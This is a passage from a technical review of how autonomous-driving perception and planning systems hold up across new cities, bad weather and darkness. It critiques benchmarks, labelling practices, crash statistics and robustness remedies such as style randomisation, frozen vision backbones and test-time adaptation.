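| Prediction | Result in Singapore |
|---|---|
| Darkening the image changes every policy's plan more than removing the pedestrian | Held |
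| The policies keep their order by planned distance | Held (correlation 0.90) |
| They keep their order by how steady the plan is when the pedestrian requires no reaction | Held, exactly at the threshold (0.60) |
| SimLingo collides most, at similar rates with and without the pedestrian in view | Held |
| Every policy's response to danger stays below a low limit | Failed for two policies |
| Over 70% of scores stay within Boston's margins of error | Failed (60%) |
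| Policies whose plans change in less similar ways under the two edits shift less between cities | Failed, with the opposite result |

The result for steadiness is weak because a random ordering of five policies would meet both of the prediction's conditions, including that SimLingo come last, about 9% of the time. The failed prediction about danger is less encouraging than it sounds. Seeing the pedestrian improved DiffusionDrive's safety by 0.09 and DiffusionDriveV2's by 0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the prediction failed only because the margins of error extended past the limit of 0.15. Recorded human driving scored 0.57 on the same scale.

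In both cities, every policy's plan changed more when the image got darker than when a pedestrian disappeared, and this weakness transferred better than any other result. Changing the plan at night can be reasonable, since a careful driver might slow down. But DiffusionDrive planned to go 37% faster in the dark copies, and its path passed 0.37 metres closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2, the only policy with lidar, slowed by 8%.

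These open-loop tests on edited images gave a policy no chance to brake later as the pedestrian got closer. That is a weak excuse for not braking in the nuScenes frames, where most pedestrians were 5 to 12 metres away and a car at 8 metres per second should already have been braking. The altered speeds are a bigger concern because AutoVLA reads four frames from each camera, and frames from a stationary car conflict with an input speed of 8 metres per second. At the recorded speeds alone, only 1 of 53 cases was genuine avoidance, which is the same rate but from a tiny sample. The images were also darkened with software, and SimLingo changed city and moved from simulated to real images at the same time, so its results can't separate the two effects.

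### Two results on driving side

Traffic keeps to the right in Boston and to the left in Singapore. Two papers from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether a driving policy can handle the switch.

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained policies to imitate 3,200 recorded scenarios from one city and tested them in another. In one Boston scene, a car driven by the Singapore policy drifted into the lane for oncoming traffic and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. The main score is the share of cars that reached their goal within nine seconds:

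| Training city | Same city | Other city | Other city, mirrored map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Singapore | 55.5% | 36.7% | 38.2% |

The last column shows results on a mirrored map of Singapore, which puts traffic on the right. Mirroring should restore whatever a Boston policy lost to the change of side, but it restored less than two points. Driving side therefore explains little of the average loss, though the head-on crash is a striking example of its effect. Wang and colleagues point instead to differences such as lane width, junction design and traffic density. Even in their home region, the policies failed to reach almost half their goals.

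The paper's remedy, NOMAD, trains the policy through self-play, in which copies of the policy drive among each other in a simulation built from the new city's map. The policy earns reward for reaching its goal and loses reward for colliding or leaving the road, while a separate penalty keeps it close to the original human-like driving. For the move from Boston to Singapore, the success rate rose to between 87% and 94% without any recorded driving from Singapore. The share of cars that failed after leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%.

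*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), released in July by the simulation company Applied Intuition, reports a policy that needed no such adaptation. It had trained only on maps of American cities, where traffic keeps right, yet it scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Realism measures how closely simulated driving matches recorded human driving. A policy trained on a larger mix of maps that included Singapore scored 0.748. The comparison is fair, but no policy in the study trained on Singapore alone.

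The inputs explain part of the difference. TerraZero's policy receives a list of nearby road segments, each with its direction relative to the car, and the map data includes each lane's legal direction, so the policy never has to work out from a picture which side to use. A policy that learns to follow the lane's direction will drive on the left in Singapore without a separate rule about sides, so the paper's description of left-hand driving as "emergent" is slightly overstated. But the inputs can't explain all of the difference, because the policies in the NOMAD paper also receive nearby lanes as data.

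The training method probably matters more. In recordings from Singapore, "keep left" and "follow the lane" nearly always lead to the same action, so a policy can imitate the recordings well by learning either rule. TerraZero's policy starts with no human examples and learns through self-play on a far larger collection of maps. It loses reward when its heading differs from the lane's direction. Its training also varies the vehicles' handling and the size of each reward, and adds roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalkers.

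Wu and colleagues credit the transfer to varied handling and rewards. This is plausible, but their transfer study has no version without that variation. On American maps, a habit of keeping right would have earned nearly the same reward, so the reward alone didn't force the policy to learn the more general rule. Self-play alone is not enough either. Wang and colleagues used a reward that didn't include lane direction. When they ran self-play only in Boston, the policy improved in Singapore but remained well behind the one that had practised on Singapore's map.

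The simulators and scores differ as well. In the NOMAD paper, the policy under test drives every moving car, so one flaw can affect several cars at once. In TerraZero's Singapore safety test, the policy drives one car while the others replay recorded paths. NOMAD's Boston policy scored 0.680 for realism in Singapore, close to the local policy's 0.701, even though it reached its goal much less often. TerraZero's near-tie in realism would therefore be weak evidence by itself. Its safety score is more convincing because it takes the lowest of four measures, one of which checks the direction of travel, and the average for Singapore was a high 0.833. Each result covers only about 100 scenarios, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

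### When the camera has to work it out

Neither paper tested perception, since both gave the policy an accurate map and the true positions of other vehicles. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on American recordings to turn camera images directly into steering angles, then tested it on highways in Queensland, Australia.

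For every extra degree that the human driver steered, the American model's output moved 0.18 degrees the wrong way on average. Mirroring the American training images increased this to 0.47 degrees. Mehraban and colleagues attribute the increase to reversed signs and other features that mirroring distorts. After further training on Australian images, the output moved the right way, by 0.22 degrees for the model first trained on unmirrored images and 0.44 degrees for the one first trained on mirrored images.

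Local data clearly helped, but the study can't show how much of the problem came from driving on the other side of the road. A left-hand bend calls for left steering in both countries, so when a model steers the wrong way, the cause may be something else, such as a different camera position. Training on the Australian images exposed the network to the new camera and the new roads at the same time. Even the best version changed its steering less than half as much as the human did. Its average error was still small, probably because highways are mostly straight.

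A difference in driving side is fairly easy to handle when a map gives the lane's direction, but harder when a network has to infer it from images. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be trained or tested in regions without detailed lane maps. It would also help less on the roads that Varma and colleagues recorded, where traffic doesn't necessarily follow the painted lanes even if a map includes them.

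### Developers' claims about new cities

Companies have good reason to think their systems can generalise. A large network trained on varied driving may learn rules that hold almost everywhere, such as stopping for obstacles, and need only a little local knowledge. TerraZero, a developer's own paper, supports this view. Policies trained on five different sets of maps, one of which contained only five artificial towns, differed by just 0.018 in average safety across the test locations.

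In 2025 Wayve, a British developer of driving software, published an account of a roadshow with real cars covering 500 cities. Wang and colleagues accept it as evidence that a large model can drive in a new city without local training if the city is similar enough to those in its training data. They add that cities with clearly different traffic still require recordings of local driving. Other developers continue to collect such data. Waymo, for example, announced in April 2025 that it would start in Tokyo with human-driven test rides.

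A tour of 500 cities can show that a system doesn't fail at once when the signs and junctions change, as older systems might well have done. It is much weaker evidence about rare accidents. Suppose a company drove 20 miles in each city without a crash, for a total of 10,000 miles. After n miles with no crash, the true rate is probably below 3/n crashes per mile (with 95% confidence). The tour would therefore rule out only rates above about one crash in 3,300 miles, which would be far worse than human drivers.

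Even that figure assumes that all 500 cities are equally risky, which is close to assuming the fourth premise. For a single city, 20 miles without a crash rule out only crash rates above about one every 7 miles. The result also depends on who chose the routes, whether it rained, and how often a safety driver took over. A demonstration that reports takeovers for each city, on routes chosen by someone outside the company, would be much more useful than a count of cities.

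An average over many cities can also hide a low score in one of them. In TerraZero's safety test, the average score was 0.544 in Las Vegas, compared with 0.82 to 0.83 in the other cities from the same dataset. The policy trained only on Las Vegas did no better there than the other policies, so unfamiliarity with the city was not the reason for the low score.

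## What benchmark construction reveals and hides

The low score in Las Vegas is visible only because Wu and colleagues published a separate score for each city. Anyone who builds a benchmark must decide which conditions to include, how to label the data, what to reward and how to combine the results. A poor choice can undermine the first premise, that the clean score measures safe behaviour, or the third, that degraded tests resemble the conditions the vehicle will meet.

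### Which conditions count, and for how much

*AD2-Bench* (Wei, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) found that tests for driving models that use language mostly showed benign conditions. The benchmark contains about 10,000 real images of harder conditions, such as fog, sandstorms and night, and the leading models of 2025 got fewer than 60% of the answers right. It may still miss some of these conditions, because an AI model filtered the images before people checked them. If the model failed to recognise a foggy street as foggy, people may never have seen that image.

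Even when a benchmark includes fog, an average can hide its effect. Suppose 2% of the scenes are foggy, and two systems get these results:

| System | Clear scenes | Foggy scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 95% | 40% | 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 40 = 93.9% |
| Steady | 94% | 90% | 0.98 × 94 + 0.02 × 90 = 93.9% |

Fog lowers the fragile system's score by 55 points in the foggy scenes but by only 1.1 points overall. The two averages are nearly equal, although the fragile system fails six times as often in fog. A separate fog score would show this, but only with enough foggy scenes. A benchmark of 1,000 scenes would have 20 foggy ones, and a score of 40% on 20 scenes has a margin of error of about 21 points either way.

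The choice of corruptions also affects which system looks most robust. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting software, ranks the same models by how much performance they lose under each of 23 corruptions, then compares the rankings. Only eight of the 253 pairs of rankings had a correlation of 0.8 or more. Swapping a few of a benchmark's corruptions could therefore change which model ranks first.

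### Real or artificial weather

Artificial weather makes paired tests easy because software can add fog to a scene without changing anything else. The results may not predict performance in real fog, but *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) reported that models that improved on artificial corruptions also became more robust to real rain, snow and fog.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) checked this for pixel-labelling networks trained on Cityscapes. It scored each network on 15 artificial corruptions and on *ACDC* (2021), a set of real images taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. The last column below is the squared correlation.

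| Artificial test | Real test | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 | 7% |

The first row doesn't fully support Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather. Artificial frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so something is wrong with the artificial fog. The last row is less surprising, since the brightness corruption makes images brighter and night makes them darker. Agnihotri and colleagues also found that a network's worst score across the 15 corruptions tracked the real scores slightly better than its average did. Benchmark makers could easily publish both the worst score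 and the average.

Making artificial weather look more realistic may not be enough to make a benchmark's rankings hold in real weather. *CrowdCC* tunes its rain and snow until certain image statistics fall within the range found in real photographs, but cautions that this doesn't show that a ranking will carry over.

In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared real and simulated weather for several sensors. They drove about 700 kilometres around Beijing in the winter of 2023–24, trained detectors on the clear-weather recordings, and tested them on recordings made in real snow and fog. They also tested the detectors on clear-weather recordings with snow or fog added by published tools, including Robo3D and MultiCorrupt. The table shows average precision for cars, out of 100.

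| Detector | Weather | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 |
| Camera | Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4–22.4 |
| Camera | Fog | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 |
| Lidar | Light snow | 54.1 | 15.1–25.6 |
| Lidar | Moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6–22.7 |
| Lidar | Fog | 37.6 | 24.4 |

The ranges leave out some results that are identical across unrelated tests (38.8 for the camera and 33.2 for the lidar). The tool apparently did not change the data in those tests, so these are probably the scores on the original clear scenes.

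If so, the lidar detector did far better in real snow than in clear weather. Yang and Bos found that snow can make a car easier for lidar to detect, but a gain of more than 20 points is hard to believe. It is more likely that the snowy recordings showed easier traffic. Wang and colleagues added simulated weather to a few clear recordings that weren't from the streets where they recorded real snow, so differences between the lidar rows reflect both the weather and the scene.

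The result for the camera in fog is more convincing. Even the harshest simulation gave almost three times the score measured in real fog, so a developer who relied on any of these fog tools would have badly overestimated the camera. Difficult traffic probably doesn't explain the gap, because the lidar detector scored above its apparent clear-weather level on the same foggy recordings.

### When bad weather comes from somewhere else

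Researchers often record rain wherever they find it, so rainy and clear recordings may come from different kinds of road. Suppose a detector finds 90% of vehicles on motorways and 60% in cities, and rain lowers both figures by 10 points. If 20% of the clear recordings come from motorways, the clear score is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66%. If 80% of the rainy recordings come from motorways, the rain score is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74%. Rain then appears to improve detection by 8 points, even though it makes detection worse on both kinds of road.

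A paired test avoids this error. ACDC matches each image taken in degraded conditions with one of the same place in normal conditions, and Fail2Drive pairs its routes in simulation. Real images never match perfectly, because the traffic changes between the two shots.

### What the annotators could see

To score a detector, someone has to list the objects in each image. If that person works from a foggy photograph, the list will leave out whatever the fog hid, and if a detector finds a hidden car, the benchmark will count it as a false alarm.

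Suppose there are ten cars in the fog and the annotator sees six. A detector finds five of those six. Software then removes some of the haze, and the detector finds all six, plus three of the hidden ones. A common score for such tests is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed objects. Against the annotator's list, F1 falls from 10/11 = 0.91 to 12/15 = 0.80. Against the ten cars that were really there, it rises from 10/15 = 0.67 to 18/19 = 0.95. The benchmark would reject a change that nearly doubled the number of cars found.

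In *CADENet*, Khairy and Elias (2026) argue that this happens in DAWN, a widely used set of bad-weather photographs that annotators labelled from the degraded images. They ran one detector on 1,327 of the photographs before and after image enhancement. After enhancement, it found 101 more labelled objects but produced 199 more detections that matched no label. Recall, the share of labelled objects found, rose by one percentage point, while F1 barely moved, from 0.7020 to 0.7015.

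Some of the 199 extra "false alarms" were certainly real objects. In one hazy photograph, the extra one is a vehicle that the annotators had left out. But Khairy and Elias didn't relabel the photographs, so nobody knows whether most of the 199 are like this or only a few.

They describe the measured F1 gain as a lower limit on the true gain. That is likely but not certain, because the detector may also have found some unlabeled objects in the original photographs and missed them after enhancement. They prefer recall as the main measure because missing labels can't lower it. But recall doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that reported cars everywhere would score 100%, even though a car that brakes for objects that aren't there can cause a crash.

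Two other choices affected the result. The researchers gave the enhancement software the correct weather label for each photograph. The system's own quick classifier recognised only 26 of 300 foggy photographs, so the test shows what enhancement could do if the system had correct labels. Foggy photographs also make up 45% of the test set, and enhancement lowered F1 by 0.8 points in fog while raising it by 2.3 in snow. The average gain over all the photographs is less than 0.1 points, but it is about 0.5 if the four kinds of weather are weighted equally.

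*ACDC* shows that better labels are possible. Its annotators could consult the matching clear image and the video from which each degraded image came. The clear image helps mostly with fixed things such as kerbs, because it was taken at a different time and won't show the same pedestrians. The annotators also marked regions where the degraded image itself was too unclear to read.

Labels made with another sensor can also miss objects. The labels in S2R-Bench come from lidar, so a car hidden from the lidar by falling snow may also be missing from the labels used to score the camera. Some researchers now have a large AI model do the labelling, because doing it by hand is so laborious. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses a model called SAM3 to label bad-weather frames, then trains a smaller detector on them. Producing training data this way takes less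 work, but using the same labels to score detectors would be risky, because a detector would be rewarded for missing the same objects as SAM3.

### Right answers without an image

A model can also score well without using the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues, in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built DriveBench (2025), which puts questions about driving scenes to 12 vision-language models, models that read images and answer in words. A typical question gives an object's position in the image and asks whether it is going ahead, turning left or turning right. The researchers then asked the same questions with a black image. Accuracy, in percent, was:

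| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

People scored 93.3% with clean images. The first three models did about as well without any images, probably because a car near the middle of the front camera's view is usually going ahead. Their scores also held up in artificial fog and snow, which a buyer could easily have mistaken for robustness. The other three models did use the images.

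Guessing can work even better on such tests when one answer dominates the source data. In the dataset DriveBench drew its questions from, "going ahead" was the right answer to 78.6% of those about the car's own behaviour. A program that always gave that answer would beat a model that analysed the road and was right 75% of the time. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but the models could still guess from an object's position.

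The scoring also penalized caution. When the question mentioned the fog, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 9 points and LLaVA-NeXT's by 14. Xie and colleagues found that models told about a corruption expressed more doubt, and some answered that the image didn't show how the object was moving. The test counts that answer as wrong, even though it may be the best possible one in thick fog and is what the fifth premise requires of a system.

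A model can also score higher because the test resembles its training data. DriveLM, a model trained on questions of the same kind, beat the others by a wide margin on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. When another language model graded the content of the same answers, DriveLM fell behind GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL. Xie and colleagues conclude that DriveLM had mostly learnt the expected wording.

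Newer models may well make better use of the image, but the test would still have the same weakness. Running it once with blank images would quickly show how much of a score comes from guessing.

### What the score rewards

A similar check in *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) exposed a weakness in Bench2Drive, the most widely used closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving models. The benchmark consists of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator and gives each model a comfort score alongside its driving score.

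The comfort score divides a drive into one-second pieces and checks whether acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits taken from human driving. The code assumed 10 readings a second when the simulator recorded 20, which doubled the calculated jerk. It also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, so the rates came out about 57 times too large. As a result, a moving car almost always failed and a stationary car always passed, so a car that drove for 20 seconds and then got stuck for 80 could score 80%.

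Across eight models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent standing still. VAD had the highest comfort score and stood still 48% of the time. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the errors and scored comfort by distance instead of time, VAD fell from first to fifth and a model called Orion rose from seventh to first. Using the original score to compare models in fog would have favoured the ones that got stuck.

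Comfort doesn't enter the driving score, but a second flaw does affect it. Some models output a path, which Bench2Drive's own controller turns into steering. The controller sometimes ignored the path and steered towards the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios, it did this in over half of all frames. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues prevented this on a set of ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. Only these two of the eight models used that controller, so the flaw doesn't affect the newer models' scores.

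One program in the test ignored all its sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the next route point. It scored 48.6 under the original rules, within five points of both UniAD and VAD. The test had only ten routes, of which the program successfully completed two and each model completed three. On these routes, the driving score was weak evidence that either model was responding to its sensor input.

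### Night tests for pedestrian braking

Crash tests by insurers and safety organisations are also benchmarks, and researchers can compare the test results with what happens on the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, began rating pedestrian automatic emergency braking in 2019. This feature brakes for a pedestrian if the driver doesn't. At first, IIHS tested it only in daylight.

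IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports that cars with pedestrian automatic emergency braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but that there was no difference at night on roads without streetlights. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, the study found reductions of 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light, and no benefit at 50 miles per hour or above. The gap matters because more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

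*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared cars of the same models with and without the feature, which was optional. People who pay for a safety feature may also drive more carefully, which could explain part of the 27% reduction in crash risk. But this is a poor explanation for the difference between lit and unlit roads, because careful drivers are presumably careful in the dark too.

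IIHS introduced a night test of pedestrian autobrake in August 2022. Of the first 23 vehicles tested, four earned the top rating (Carrier Management, 2022) and 12 received a basic rating or no credit. Eight of those 12 had earned one of the top two ratings in daylight, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*. The daylight rating had measured a real benefit, but buyers would have been wrong to expect the same benefit on a dark country road.

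In 2024, IIHS replaced its separate day and night ratings with a combined rating (IIHS, 2025). IIHS's *Front crash prevention* describes the new tests, in which a child runs out from behind parked cars in daylight and an adult crosses the road or walks along it in the dark. The fastest runs are at 37 miles per hour, well below the speeds at which the crash study found no benefit. Later results were better, and Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybertruck, Volkswagen ID Buzz, Ford F-150 Lightning, And More New EVs* lists five electric vehicles with the top rating, including the Cybertruck and the BMW i4.

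Carmakers seem to respond to what IIHS measures. When it introduced a harder test of braking for other vehicles, only three of the first ten small SUVs passed. Less than a year later, 22 of 30 vehicles did, according to *Automakers Respond Quickly to New IIHS Front Crash-Prevention Test*, though the two groups contained different kinds of vehicle. By the IIHS awards for 2026, more than 77% of the new models tested had passed. This is a good reason to include darkness in an official test, but carmakers have little incentive to improve braking in rain if no rating depends on it. Only a new crash study can show whether the better night ratings have reduced night-time crashes.

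### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

In its 2026 rules, the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) kept the traditional track tests as a "standard range" and added robustness layers, which repeat a scenario with something changed. Some layers test perception by adding darkness, glare, roadside clutter, rain, fog, dirt or ice. Others change the speed or heading of the other vehicle, or replace the robot driver with a person.

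Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, measured how much the layers affect sensors. They fitted a production camera and radar to a saloon car and compared what each detected with the true position of another vehicle, known to within about 2 centimetres. In darkness the camera detected the vehicle much less often and measured its distance and speed less accurately. The radar, which doesn't need light, was barely affected. Changing the vehicle's heading also made the camera miss it more often beyond 100 metres, although Euro NCAP meant that layer to test decisions rather than perception.

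The study left out rain, fog and dirt. Under the new rules, carmakers often show how their cars perform in these conditions with data from public roads instead of a track test. These data can include real fog, but seldom the same scene in clear air, and a carmaker may have some freedom over which drives to submit. Having an independent laboratory repeat a few scenarios in a fog chamber would be a stronger check.

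Perez and colleagues suggest that carmakers can meet most of the new requirements by tuning how the car reacts, without buying better sensors. Their results support this for small changes in another vehicle's movement, but not for weather, which they didn't test and expect to have a significant effect. Tuning also can't help much in the dark if the camera hasn't detected anything to react to.

### Fleet mileage

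The crash record of a robotaxi fleet avoids most of these problems. The fog is real, nobody has to label the images, and safety is measured by crashes. But the operator decides where and when the cars drive, so the record, like a benchmark, covers only the conditions someone chose.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) of Waymo studied 56.7 million miles that the company's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, they estimate that the cars had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence of safety in those cities. San Francisco has fog, but snow is rare in all four cities, so the result is limited evidence of how safe the cars would be in a Minneapolis winter.

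Even 56.7 million miles may include few in any one degraded condition. Suppose 1% of them, or 567,000, were in thick fog, and human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. By the 3/n rule, having no injury crashes in the fog would rule out only rates above about 5.3 per million miles. The company still couldn't show that its fleet was as safe as human drivers in fog, even if the fleet were far safer overall.

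In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) tried to separate the conditions by comparing crash reports for automated and human-driven vehicles. They found that the odds of an automated vehicle being involved were 5.25 times higher at dawn or dusk. Many readers took this to mean that automated cars are five times as dangerous in low light.

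The figure can't establish that, because crash reports don't include the miles that passed without a crash. In a simplified comparison of dusk with daylight, the odds ratio is a product of two things:

odds ratio = (R_auto / R_human) × (M_auto / M_human)

R is a group's crash rate per mile at dusk divided by its rate in daylight, and M is its mileage at dusk divided by its mileage in daylight. If M were five times as high for robotaxis as for other cars, the ratio would be 5 even if R were the same for both groups.

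The ratio would also be 5 if automated cars had the same pattern of mileage as human drivers but crashed 80% less often in daylight and equally often at dusk. They would be no more dangerous than human drivers at any hour, but they would lose their whole safety advantage in low light. This is the possibility a buyer most needs to know about, and it can't be told apart from a fleet that works more at dusk using crash reports alone. Operators could show which is true by publishing their mileage by light and weather alongside their crashes.

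## Whether trained remedies reach new conditions

An operator that records more crashes at dusk could add radar or lidar to its cars, but changing the software is usually cheaper. Developers can train the network on images corrupted with noise, blur or fog. They can restyle training scenes at random, making the same street snowy, dusty or sepia, so that the network relies less on colour and texture. They can take a general-purpose vision network trained on a huge collection of web images, freeze its weights, and train only the planner on top. They can also let the network keep adjusting while the car drives, or leave the driving model unchanged and add a supervising system that takes over in situations the model handles badly.

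Trained remedies can raise a score in conditions the developers had in mind. But no developer can list every mixture of slush, glare and dirt that a car will meet, so a remedy also has to work in held-out conditions, meaning ones the developers didn't use to train or adjust it. Many studies hold out much less, such as new photographs with a familiar corruption.

### An older warning

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on one distortion and tested them on others. The classifiers chose among 16 kinds of object, so guessing would score 6.25%. A network trained on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, beat people at recognising objects through that noise. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on uniform noise,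 even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

Some training does carry over, and Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offer an explanation. They trained networks on images overlaid with shifted copies of themselves. These networks did better on motion blur, which they had never seen, while networks trained on colour changes did not. Overlaid copies look blurred, so the training had included something close to the test. They measured closeness as

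distance = min over a of ‖f(a) − mean f(c)‖

Here f is the average change that an alteration makes to a standard network's internal description of an image, a is any training alteration, and c stands for samples of the test corruption. The distance is small if even one training alteration resembles the corruption. Across 512 training recipes, the distance had a rank correlation with error above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions.

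Mintun and colleagues then built a test from corruptions chosen to be unlike the usual ones. Training methods designed for robustness did markedly worse on it, though some still beat ordinary training. Leaving a test corruption out of training is therefore not enough to make it new to the model, because the training images may include similar corruptions. But only a small share of those images has to resemble a corruption for training to help with it, so a broad mix has a fair chance of covering a condition that nobody thought of.

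### navdream

*The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the image generator Flux to change the appearance of 2,304 scenes from NAVSIM while keeping the streets, traffic and recorded human path the same. Each scene was restyled in ten ways: heavy rain, heavy snow, light dust, dawn, dusk, dappled light, digital noise, motion blur, a vintage photograph and the toy-like look of a simulator. The resulting benchmark, navdream, appeared in February 2026.

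The researchers used five styles and 40% of the scenes for randomised training, and tested on the other five styles in the remaining scenes. They compared three kinds of planner. LTF predicts a path directly, DiffusionDrive refines a rough path in steps, and GTRS-Dense picks the best path from a large set of candidates. They tested each with its ordinary vision network, with randomised training, and with a frozen network called DINOv3 that had not been trained on restyled images. The table gives NAVSIM's combined score and its at-fault collision component, both out of 100, where higher is better.

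| Planner | Version | Score, original images | Score, unseen styles | Collision component, original → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | Ordinary | 84.5 | 76.0 | 97.8 → 94.7 |
| LTF | Randomised | 85.2 | 81.9 | 98.1 → 97.2 |
| LTF | Frozen DINOv3 | 85.7 | 84.8 | 97.8 → 97.3 |
| DiffusionDrive | Ordinary | 87.3 | 80.4 | 98.4 → 96.6 |
| DiffusionDrive | Randomised | 86.6 | 82.0 | 98.2 → 96.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | Frozen DINOv3 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 98.3 → 97.7 |
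| GTRS-Dense | Ordinary | 87.9 | 82.9 | 99.0 → 97.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | Randomised | 87.9 | 85.2 | 98.7 → 98.3 |
| GTRS-Dense | Frozen DINOv3 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 98.5 → 98.3 |

Randomised training cut the loss by a third to three-fifths, and the frozen network cut it by about nine-tenths. Scores on the original images were almost no help in predicting this, since the three versions of each planner scored within 1.2 points of each other.

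The frozen network's lead over randomised training is much smaller on collisions, at 0.1, 0.8 and 0 points. Most of its advantage came from keeping the car on the drivable road. Leaving the road is dangerous too, but a buyer worried mainly about collisions would have only a weak reason to prefer the frozen network. The two remedies also scored nearly the same with LTF and GTRS-Dense on navhard, a harder NAVSIM test with reacting traffic and no restyling.

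DINOv3 is far larger than the network it replaced in LTF, so size might explain the result. Wang and colleagues partly ruled this out by using a smaller DINOv3 and training LTF in two ways. With the vision network frozen, the planner scored 86.4 on the original images and 84.5 on the unseen styles. With the vision network retrained along with the planner, it scored 86.4 and 79.9. Retraining on ordinary driving images evidently replaced general features with ones that depend on how those images look. The retrained version scored slightly higher on NAVSIM's standard test, 86.8 against 86.4, so a developer choosing by that clean benchmark would have picked the version that did worse on unseen styles.

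The unseen styles were new to the planners but probably not to DINOv3, because a huge collection of web images is bound to include rain, snow and old photographs. DINOv3 can still be used in rain, but there is less reason to expect the same benefit with, say, road salt on a car's camera. The randomised planners may also have trained on near copies of the test styles. The instructions for dawn and dusk both asked for low, warm light and long shadows, and the paper doesn't list which styles were in which group. Any overlap would have helped randomised training, which still did worse.

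### What restyled images can show about rain

For heavy rain, the researchers instructed the generator to add dense raindrops, splashes and a slightly blurred distance to a clear image. They wanted every car and kerb to stay where it was, so navdream is a good test of whether a network misreads a street that looks unfamiliar. It is poorly suited to testing rain that hides a pedestrian completely, because a restyled image that hid one would have failed at its purpose. The frozen network's loss of less than one point therefore doesn't predict how it would perform in a real storm.

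Restyling also leaves the road's grip unchanged, and the score still rewards progress as if the weather were fine. The ordinary GTRS-Dense's progress score fell from 81.8 to 75.9 on the unseen styles, while the frozen version's stayed at about 82. Some of the slowing that lowered the ordinary version's score may have been sensible.

The published navdream scores average the five unseen styles together, so they don't show performance in rain separately, and none of the ten styles is fog. The test is also open-loop. Still, if one version scores higher than another on navdream, that is good evidence that it depends less on appearance, which is a reason to test it in real rain.

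### Adapting while driving

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (November 2026) takes a different approach, in which the car's software keeps learning on the road without labels. The method, P²-TTA, adjusts about one in 10,000 of the network's weights after each frame, which takes about 20 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. (The paper's summary gives the share as 0.11%, but its own table shows 0.11 per thousand.) The software tries to reduce

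loss = average uncertainty + λ × (predicted position − observed position)²

For a detection with confidence q, the uncertainty is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is greatest at q = 0.5 and zero when q is 0 or 1. Reducing it pushes q toward 0 or 1 but doesn't necessarily make the detection more correct. A faint pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.4 could end up at 0.9 or at 0.1. The second term compares the car's current position with the one predicted in an earlier plan, and λ sets its weight. The software undoes any adjustment that doesn't reduce this second term.

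The main tests added heavy random noise to nuScenes recordings, and further tests added severe artificial fog instead. Recovery is the share of the loss that adaptation removed. For fog, it is

recovery = (fog − adapted) / (fog − clean)

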